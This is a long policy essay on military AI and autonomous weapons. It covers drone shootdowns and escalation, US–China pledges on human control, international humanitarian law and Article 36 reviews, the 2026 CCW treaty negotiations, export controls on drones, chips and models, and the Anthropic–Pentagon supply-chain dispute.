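There is a good case that uncrewed forces make crises safer, because governments find it easier to accept the loss of a machine than the loss of a crew. In 2019 President Trump called off air strikes on Iran that were planned in response to the loss of a drone. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans brought it down in the water. The United States protested and resumed its flights, but did not retaliate with force.

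Two incidents on Turkey's border with Syria in 2015 allow a rough comparison between the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October Turkey shot down a drone that American officials believed was Russian. Moscow denied owning it, which gave it a way to let the matter drop. In November Turkey shot down a Russian bomber and one of its crew died, which left Moscow without that way out. Russia imposed sanctions on Turkey and sent advanced air-defence missiles to Syria, though it did not attack Turkey.

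In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg also found that national-security professionals who lost a drone in his games responded less forcefully than those who lost a crewed aircraft.

Such restraint can fail once people are involved. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then sent crewed jets to bomb the drone's control station. Syrian air defences shot down one of the jets, and Israel responded with a much larger wave of strikes. As in RAND's game, the clash began with an uncrewed system and escalated after crews were put in danger.

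Governments may also take more risks with drones. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 20% chance of leading to armed retaliation and the loss of a drone only 4%. If a government loses ten drones where it would have lost one crewed aircraft, the expected number of retaliations doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4. The shootdowns support the view that losing a drone is less dangerous than losing a crewed aircraft, but because the real numbers are unknown, they don't show that a world with many more drones is safer.

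Better information can calm a crisis too. In 1961 American satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had perhaps 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers, far fewer than some officials had feared. AI that checks warnings against many sensors could provide similar reassurance. But if it also locates the mobile launchers a rival needs for retaliation, that rival may feel pressure to use them early. So knowing whether an attack is under way is more clearly stabilising than knowing where to strike.

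### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement did not define control or provide a means of verification. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some commitment of this kind.

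The two governments have since added to the statement without turning it into a treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

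US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Unlike the 2024 statement, this covers more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" requires less than having control. Taken literally, the agreement would also rule out ship defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically, which neither navy is likely to give up. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

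Both commitments cover the final decision but not the software used to prepare it. A president with five minutes to decide whether to approve a nuclear strike could rely on a model to summarize the warning and list the options, and still comply with both.

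## The law of war, national policy and the treaty talks

The American and Chinese promises to keep people involved in military decisions are political statements that no court can enforce. International humanitarian law (IHL) does bind governments, and it already applies to autonomous weapons. The treaty talks in Geneva have mostly been about whether that law is enough, which depends on the weapon and where an officer uses it.

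### Two targets and three rules

A navy might launch a loitering munition like the Harpy over empty ocean to hit an enemy warship's air-defence radar. An army might release a small drone over a crowded street to kill enemy fighters, whom its detector recognises by their rifles. No operator would see either target before the attack.

| Rule | Radar at sea | Fighter in a crowded street |
|---|---|---|
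| Distinction | The signal identifies military equipment that civilians don't use | A rifle doesn't prove that its owner is a fighter, and a fighter may be surrendering |
| Proportionality | Almost no civilian harm to weigh | The answer changes whenever someone walks past |
| Precautions | Planners can check shipping and limit the area and time before launch | Someone has to watch the target until impact and be able to cancel |

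The naval weapon can probably satisfy all three rules if planners know who else uses the same radar. A neutral navy may have bought the same model, and an enemy crew that has surrendered may have left its radar on.

The case at sea is easy mainly because the facts rarely change after launch. If civilians enter the danger area at random, at an average rate of λ, the chance that none has entered after a time t is

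chance that the area is still clear = e^(−λt)

If one fishing boat enters the search area every ten days on average, the chance that none will enter during a two-hour search is about 99%. If one passer-by enters a drone's blast area every ten seconds on average, the chance that nobody has entered falls to 37% after ten seconds. An officer's assessment before launch is therefore very likely to hold when a munition reaches a ship, but unreliable by the time a drone reaches a street.

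Even if the drone's detector never mistook an umbrella for a rifle, it could not establish whether a person holding a rifle was a fighter, a police officer or a shopkeeper guarding the door. IHL also protects fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, and people surrender in many ways.

Proportionality is harder still. Software can count the people in a picture and estimate a blast radius, but the law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. *Out of the Loop* (2013), by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, argues that commanders can make this judgement in advance and set a cautious limit for the weapon. An officer might, for example, forbid any attack when the drone detects a civilian within 50 metres. In a crowded street, that limit would stop nearly every attack. This is the lawful result, but it leaves the army little reason to send the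 drone. The limit also doesn't protect civilians behind a wall, whom the camera can't see.

International humanitarian law (IHL) neither bans autonomous weapons as a class nor permits all of them. Governments that think existing law is enough tend to be thinking of weapons used on ships, while those that want new rules tend to be thinking of weapons used in city streets.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

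Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, then whether it causes needless suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. If the weapon passes, they consider how the armed forces expect to use it and may attach conditions, such as use only at sea.

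Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Turkey hasn't joined either. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the Geneva talks in September that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

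An artillery shell does not change between its legal review and its use, but engineers may retrain an autonomous weapon's detector in that time. To be 95% confident that a detector mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, testers have to show it about 3,000 different civilian vehicles (3 / 0.001) without it making a mistake. If engineers retrain it every two weeks, testers would have to repeat this 26 times a year, and each result would hold only for landscapes like those in the test.

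Under a workable procedure, lawyers would approve one version of the software for named targets and places. Each update would go through automatic tests, and the lawyers would review it again if it added a type of target, moved the weapon to a new environment or raised the error rate above an agreed limit. This procedure can't work for a weapon that keeps learning after activation, because nobody will have tested the version that attacks.

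Reviewers also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. Conn (2025), in a paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, explains that a weapon's code, sensors, outside networks and user inputs are linked, so an error in one may have a "domino effect" on another. For example, a change to a map server could alter how an approved drone behaves even if the drone itself is unchanged.

### The responsibility gap

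The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this could face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument about the aircraft runs roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces can fight justly only if they can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause.
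2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, because an autonomous system makes choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the commander does not control which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. There is no other candidate, so armed forces should not use such weapons.

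Those who hold commanders responsible reject the third premise. They argue that an officer who releases the weapon is responsible for doing so, just like an officer who shells a town without checking who lives there. Sparrow replies that holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous, until the commander is being blamed for bad luck.

Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and form something like reasons of their own. The weapons now in use do much less. A drone that searches for tanks follows limits that people chose before launch. If it hits a bus, investigators can ask who set its confidence threshold and who knew that buses used the road. For such weapons, the commanders' side has the stronger argument.

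Individual criminal responsibility can be hard to establish when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm. Most war crimes require intent, or at least knowledge of a serious risk, and an officer who followed every procedure may have had neither. The state still owes reparation for violations by its forces, whatever weapon they used, even if no individual can be convicted.

The first premise is also open to doubt. People die in ordinary wars when a missile's fin jams, and few conclude that missiles are immoral because nobody is to blame. The gap in responsibility would be a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they caused such deaths much more often or made them much harder to investigate. Investigations can stall even when no autonomous weapon is involved. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, and nine months later the Pentagon had not released its findings.

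### The dignity argument

Peter Asaro's *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) makes an argument that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary unless someone has weighed the reasons for and against it in that case.
2. To weigh them, one must understand the value of a human life and be able to decide against taking it.
3. Software that compares sensor data with a target profile can do neither.
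4. A person whom an autonomous weapon selects and kills therefore dies arbitrarily, however accurate the weapon is.

Asaro draws a comparison with the courts, where few people would accept an automatic death sentence, even from a machine with a lower error rate than human judges.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin answers that soldiers often fall short of this standard. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or anger and can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks an attack unless the attack complies with rules of war written into the software. But he doesn't claim that machines can yet outperform soldiers, and has supported a moratorium until they do.

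Arkin's reply is about how many people are wrongly killed, but Asaro argues that lowering that number would not be enough. They disagree about the first premise of Asaro's argument, which seems too strong as it stands. Gunners who shell a trench don't consider each soldier in it, and IHL allows them to fire. Asaro could reply that someone at least judged that attack, but the officer who released the drone also judged whether to attack. Asaro's argument is strongest when a weapon selects people one by one, as in the crowded street, and it doesn't apply to attacks on an unmanned radar.

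### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets conditions on the design and testing of autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to approve most new ones, but it doesn't ban any kind. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. In a 2023 commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre concludes that the Pentagon therefore can't field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The directive also calls for protection against tampering, and for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

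Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after software changes. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. People who authorise or operate the weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The directive therefore assigns responsibility to people who would be excused under Sparrow's third premise.

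In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Pentagon can revise the directive without publishing the new version, but the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of making a change.

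Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Some members want firm limits. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed an AI Guardrails Act, which would also stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. A limit in law would matter because a president can rewrite a directive without Congress.

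### Thirteen years of talks

The members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal expert group followed. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people can't transfer their responsibility to machines.

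In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording, which the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls "a carefully crafted formula", allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same text. Support for negotiations then grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that more than 70 states, including a group of African states, held this view by the end of the March 2026 session.

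The UN General Assembly has dealt with the subject in parallel. It cannot bind states on such matters, but it decides by vote, so no single government can block a resolution. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and a second in 2024, by 166 to 3, which led to consultations in New York. The United States supported the first, but it and Russia voted against another in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

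### The September 2026 text

The expert group adopted its final report on Friday 4 September, after the chair had proposed that delegates "stop the clock" to finish in time. The session actually ended early the next morning. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls the agreement a significant diplomatic breakthrough but its description of the weapons a mixed success.

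Delegations deleted much of the draft on the last day. Tan, relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. The table combines the deletions Tan lists with those in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

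| Deleted | What it would have affected |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Limits that apply before a weapon exists |
| International law other than IHL | Human rights law, which also protects people outside armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Arguments such as Asaro's |
| Predictability and reliability | Testing and weapons reviews |
| Explainability and traceability | Finding out who was responsible |
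| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Attacks on targets nobody has checked |

The last deletion, of a duty to review every target before a strike, drew the most attention. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) singles it out in its opening sentence. Read strictly, that duty would ban autonomous weapons, because a weapon isn't autonomous if a person has approved every target. The two governments were never likely to accept a ban. The other deletions are harder to defend, at least for Washington, because the Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing and auditable technology for its own weapons. American diplomats may have objected only to making these standards international, or they may have expected the new directive to drop them. Publication of the revised directive would help to show which explanation is right.

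States still disagree about the text that survived, despite the consensus on it. Turkey joined that consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in several paragraphs only restates each state's existing obligations. It also said that references to human control don't require constant control of a weapon, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

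Six weeks later, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that the seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a finished draft in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

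The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks went ahead informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays reports from NPR and Politico.

A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan early in the week. But the CCW decides by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was weakened on the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".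 Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

In the final document, states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". He also told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the process should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate, although the decision no longer contains that language about forbidding and regulating weapons.

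The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the group is now to draft an instrument rather than only elements of one. The same consensus rule will apply to every sentence of the draft and to the decision on its legal force, so Russia or the United States can block it at either point.

*Lowest Common Denominator*, a 2026 study of these talks by Geith, helps explain the result. Negotiators who need consensus normally make concessions until they converge. Geith found that several great powers consistently opposed new rules while weaker states formed coalitions to gain strength, and that the combination hindered convergence. In November the treaty's supporters eventually made concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing, and their opponents had no such fear, since a failed conference would also have produced no new rules.

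### Who wants what

| Party | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms | Existing law is enough; precise weapons may spare civilians |
| Russia | No treaty negotiations | Existing law is enough; rules must respect defence interests |
| China | Ban only a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons | Agree on definitions first and keep useful technology legal |
| France and Germany | A "hybrid document" (France); an "international instrument" (Germany) | Apparently to keep the military powers involved |
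| Group of seven | A binding protocol | The laws of war were not designed for automated targeting |
| ICRC | Binding rules within a year | Users can't foresee whom or what the weapon will strike |
| Stop Killer Robots | A binding treaty, with a ban on weapons that target people | Armed forces are already using the technology |

China's position sounds stricter than it is. In a 2022 working paper, China defined an unacceptable weapon by five features: it is lethal, works without human intervention, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself to exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to qualify, a ban would not make China give up anything it wants, because no army wants a weapon it can't stop.

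European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the group of seven, while two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and would restrict the rest by type of target, place and duration. Its ban would cover the drone in the street and leave the munition at sea lawful, which fits both the IHL analysis and the strongest version of Asaro's argument. Before the September session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's prohibitions.

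The published counts of supporters measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Automated Decision Research lists about 130 that have signalled support for a new treaty in any forum. The 163 votes in New York were for a resolution that commits no state to a treaty. It is safe to conclude that most states want binding rules, but few of the countries that build the weapons are among them.

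### Checking a software setting

Inspectors can count missiles and measure stocks of chemicals, but they can't see from the outside whether a drone needs its operator's approval to attack. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, would look the same with its approval step removed. An army could also change the software on a thousand drones within hours of passing an inspection.

Examining the code would help only a little. Turkey has declared that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data, and few armed forces would let a rival study how their weapons recognise targets. Inspectors also could not tell whether the code they saw was the code used in the deployed weapons.

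In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces store the sensor data and the operator's command for every attack. The forces would compute a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit only the hash with a treaty organisation. If someone later alleged that an attack was unlawful, the state would hand over the record of that attack and inspectors would recompute the hash. A match would show that nobody had edited the record since the deposit.

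If a state fakes the human command in 1% of its records, inspectors who check 100 records at random have a 63% chance of drawing at least one fake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and those who check 300 have a 95% chance. But they may not recognise it, since software can imitate the press of a button. The state could also leave attacks out of the records. Even a genuine command doesn't show that the operator had enough time and information to exercise judgement.

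Evidence from the battlefield may be more useful than inspections. Ukrainian investigators drew their conclusions about the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia from its missing antennas and the target list in its unencrypted computer. But encryption would have hidden the list, and wreckage often burns. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to check from such evidence than a general requirement of human control, because a target list that includes people is itself evidence of a violation, while the absence of an operator is hard to prove.

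A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale. But those lasers offered little military advantage, while autonomous guidance keeps a drone useful when jamming cuts its link to the operator. A government that suspects its enemy of breaking a ban on autonomous weapons will therefore be under much more pressure to break it too than it would be with blinding lasers.

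### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of weapons bans have negotiated outside the CCW before. In 1996 its members agreed only to restrict landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and within a year they had a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which led to a treaty in 2008. States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, which produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to act outside the CCW.

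A separate treaty could contain everything that the United States and Russia removed in Geneva, and the states negotiating it could adopt it by vote. The main military powers would almost certainly not join. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. The mine treaty still had some influence beyond its roughly 160 members, because the open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended.

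That influence may not carry over to autonomous weapons. Mines are distinct objects with no civilian use, so governments can destroy their stocks and companies can stop making them. Autonomy, by contrast, may be just one mode of a drone that a member state is allowed to own. Support for a ban can also weaken when a neighbour becomes threatening. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia, and they are now buying drones.

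A treaty that banned only weapons that select people as targets would have the best chance of influencing states that did not join. Its members would give up little that helps them against tanks, ships or missiles, and investigators could check wreckage for signs of a banned weapon. A broader treaty that required human control of every attack would in theory protect more people, but more of the states facing Russia would not join.

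The CCW's one advantage is that an agreement there would bind the countries that make the weapons. An agreement is worth waiting for only if those countries are prepared to accept something by 2028. The seven states could use the two years to prepare a separate text, so that their opponents could no longer get their way by letting the talks fail. They would also have to decide whether a treaty should stop their companies from selling cameras, chips and software to countries that remain outside it.

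## Export controls, legal exemptions and company terms

Governments already use export controls to restrict sales of cameras, chips and software, without waiting for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most AI laws exempt armed forces. Suppliers' terms of use might restrict military AI, but an army can often replace a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

### How an export-control list works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, maintains a list of dual-use items that its members apply through their own laws. The European Union does so in Regulation 2021/821, and the United States does so in its Export Administration Regulations, which add many entries of their own. To decide whether an export needs a licence, officials consider whether the item exceeds a technical threshold, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An item below every threshold can still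 need a licence because of the buyer or the destination.

The Wassenaar export-control list covers civilian drones that can fly beyond their operator's sight if they can stay in the air for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. DJI rates its Mavic 3, a camera drone popular with both armies in Ukraine, at 46 minutes and winds of 12 metres a second (43.2 km/h), so it falls outside the list by about 3 km/h. Most small video-piloted attack drones also fall outside it because they fly for less than half an hour. These thresholds suit long-range surveillance aircraft much better than the drones that do most of the damage at the front. A separate munitions list covers drones that a company designs or modifies for military use, whatever their flight time.

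For AI chips, the main American threshold uses a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The export-control threshold is 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power densely. In January 2026 the US began reviewing exports of H100-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The most powerful Jetson Orin, the small Nvidia computer found in Russian drones, scores only about 1,100. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many robots and factory cameras.

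Export controls don't cover a detector that anyone can download. The Wassenaar list, the EU regulation and the American rules all exempt published software, though the American rules make narrow exceptions for encryption. In 2020 the United States began requiring a licence to export one narrow type of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, but this requirement didn't apply to published software either. Officials can still control help with the software, so an engineer who retrains a free detector to recognise tanks for a foreign army may need a licence for that service.

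Neither the Wassenaar list nor the EU's has an entry for model weights (a model's trained parameters). In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a US entry for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even without the exemption, the models that armies are adapting would have fallen below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. For DeepSeek's V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

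| Item | Where the rules apply | Where it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | An hour's endurance, or 30 minutes in strong gusts; any military design | Most small attack drones built from hobby parts |
| AI chip | US threshold for data-centre chips; bans on sales to Russia | A Jetson sold to a reseller in a third country |
| Published detector | Paid help for a foreign army, in some cases | The download itself |
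| Open-weight model | No list entry | Everywhere, once someone has published it |

A hosted model is easier to control than a published one because its owner can cut off access. The headline of TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under US government orders.

Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, exporters need permission to export an unlisted item if the authorities tell them it may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. If exporters know of such a use themselves, they must notify the authorities. The rule works poorly when a buyer lies about the intended use of items such as factory robots.

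### Parts that reach Russia anyway

Western governments banned most sales of electronics to Russia in 2022, so whether a Jetson can be exported depends more on its destination than on the technical threshold. That year RUSI, a British defence think tank, identified at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons. Many of those parts may have arrived before the bans, but the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts found that Russia's imports of goods important to the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the sanctions.

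Two companies in Brooklyn bought electronics from American suppliers and sent more than $7 million worth to Russia through places such as Turkey and Hong Kong. Investigators found parts of the same make and model in Russian weapons in Ukraine. An American court sentenced Nikolay Goltsev, one of the organisers, to 40 months in prison.

Export controls raise prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for others. An increase that large hurts a factory that buys machine tools, but it hardly affects whether a guidance computer is worth adding to a drone. A $500 drone with a $300 computer and a 75% hit rate costs about $1,070 per hit. If the computer's price rises by 87%, the cost per hit is about $1,410, still far below the $4,000 for the same drone without guidance at a 12.5%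 hit rate. The computer would have to cost $2,500 for the guided drone to cost as much per hit as the unguided one.

### China's controls on drone parts

China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, so its export controls can affect both sides of the war in Ukraine. In September 2023 it began to require export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radios and lasers, and banned exports of any civilian drone for military use. It revised the list a year later, adding some components and dropping temporary limits on certain consumer drones.

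China has used its power over the drone trade unevenly. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on the American company Skydio, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. President Zelenskyy said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while continuing to sell them to Russia, which Beijing denied. According to Chinese customs data reported by The Washington Post, China exported about 528,000 kilometres of optical fibre to Russia in August 2025 and little more than 100 to Ukraine. At 20 kilometres per drone, Russia's fibre would be enough for about 26,000 drones, though part of it presumably went into telephone networks, and Ukraine may have bought fibre through other countries.

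### Why civilian AI law exempts armed forces

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed civilian law on AI, does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)). The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

Suppose a company sells software that searches drone video for a particular face. If the police buy it, the AI Act classes it as high-risk, so the maker has to document the training data, test the accuracy, keep logs and design the software so that people can oversee it. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments may exempt the police from that. The Act also forbids the police to search crowds in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnap victim. None of these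 rules apply if an army buys the same software to find an enemy commander.

| How the company supplies it | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| To the police only | Yes |
| To the army only | No |
| One product for both | The maker must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
| An army version lent to the police | Yes, for the police use |

The law may therefore require more checks before an arrest than before an air strike. There are three reasons for the exemption: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, a public register of targeting software would help an enemy, and IHL already governs attacks. But IHL has no equivalent of the Act's detailed rules on documentation and testing, and armed forces could follow such rules while keeping the records secret. The exemption also gives companies a reason to make a military-only version of a product. An army that bought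 it instead of the police version would lose the benefit of the checks the Act requires.

### Suppliers' terms before 2026

Where no law applies, a supplier's terms of use may be the only written limit on how an army uses a model. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

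| Company | Earlier rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons (2018) | Principles since 2025 promise human oversight and respect for international law |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | Removed in January 2024; a ban on developing weapons stayed |
| Meta | No military use of Llama | Exceptions since November 2024 for US agencies and their contractors, later for allies |
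| DeepSeek | No military use of the first V3 | No such limit in the licence for R1 (January 2025) |
| Anthropic | Broad limits on weapons and surveillance | Two limits left for the Pentagon by early 2026 |

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, in March 2025. The terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with both limits in place, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

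That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

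A second dispute, over the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made things worse. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and the California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

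On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of the label on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

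### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Scope | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
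| Court | Federal district court in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Label struck down, 27 August | Label upheld, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memorandum by Michael contained the government's entire rationale. The government's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also struck down Trump's ban and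 Hegseth's order to contractors.

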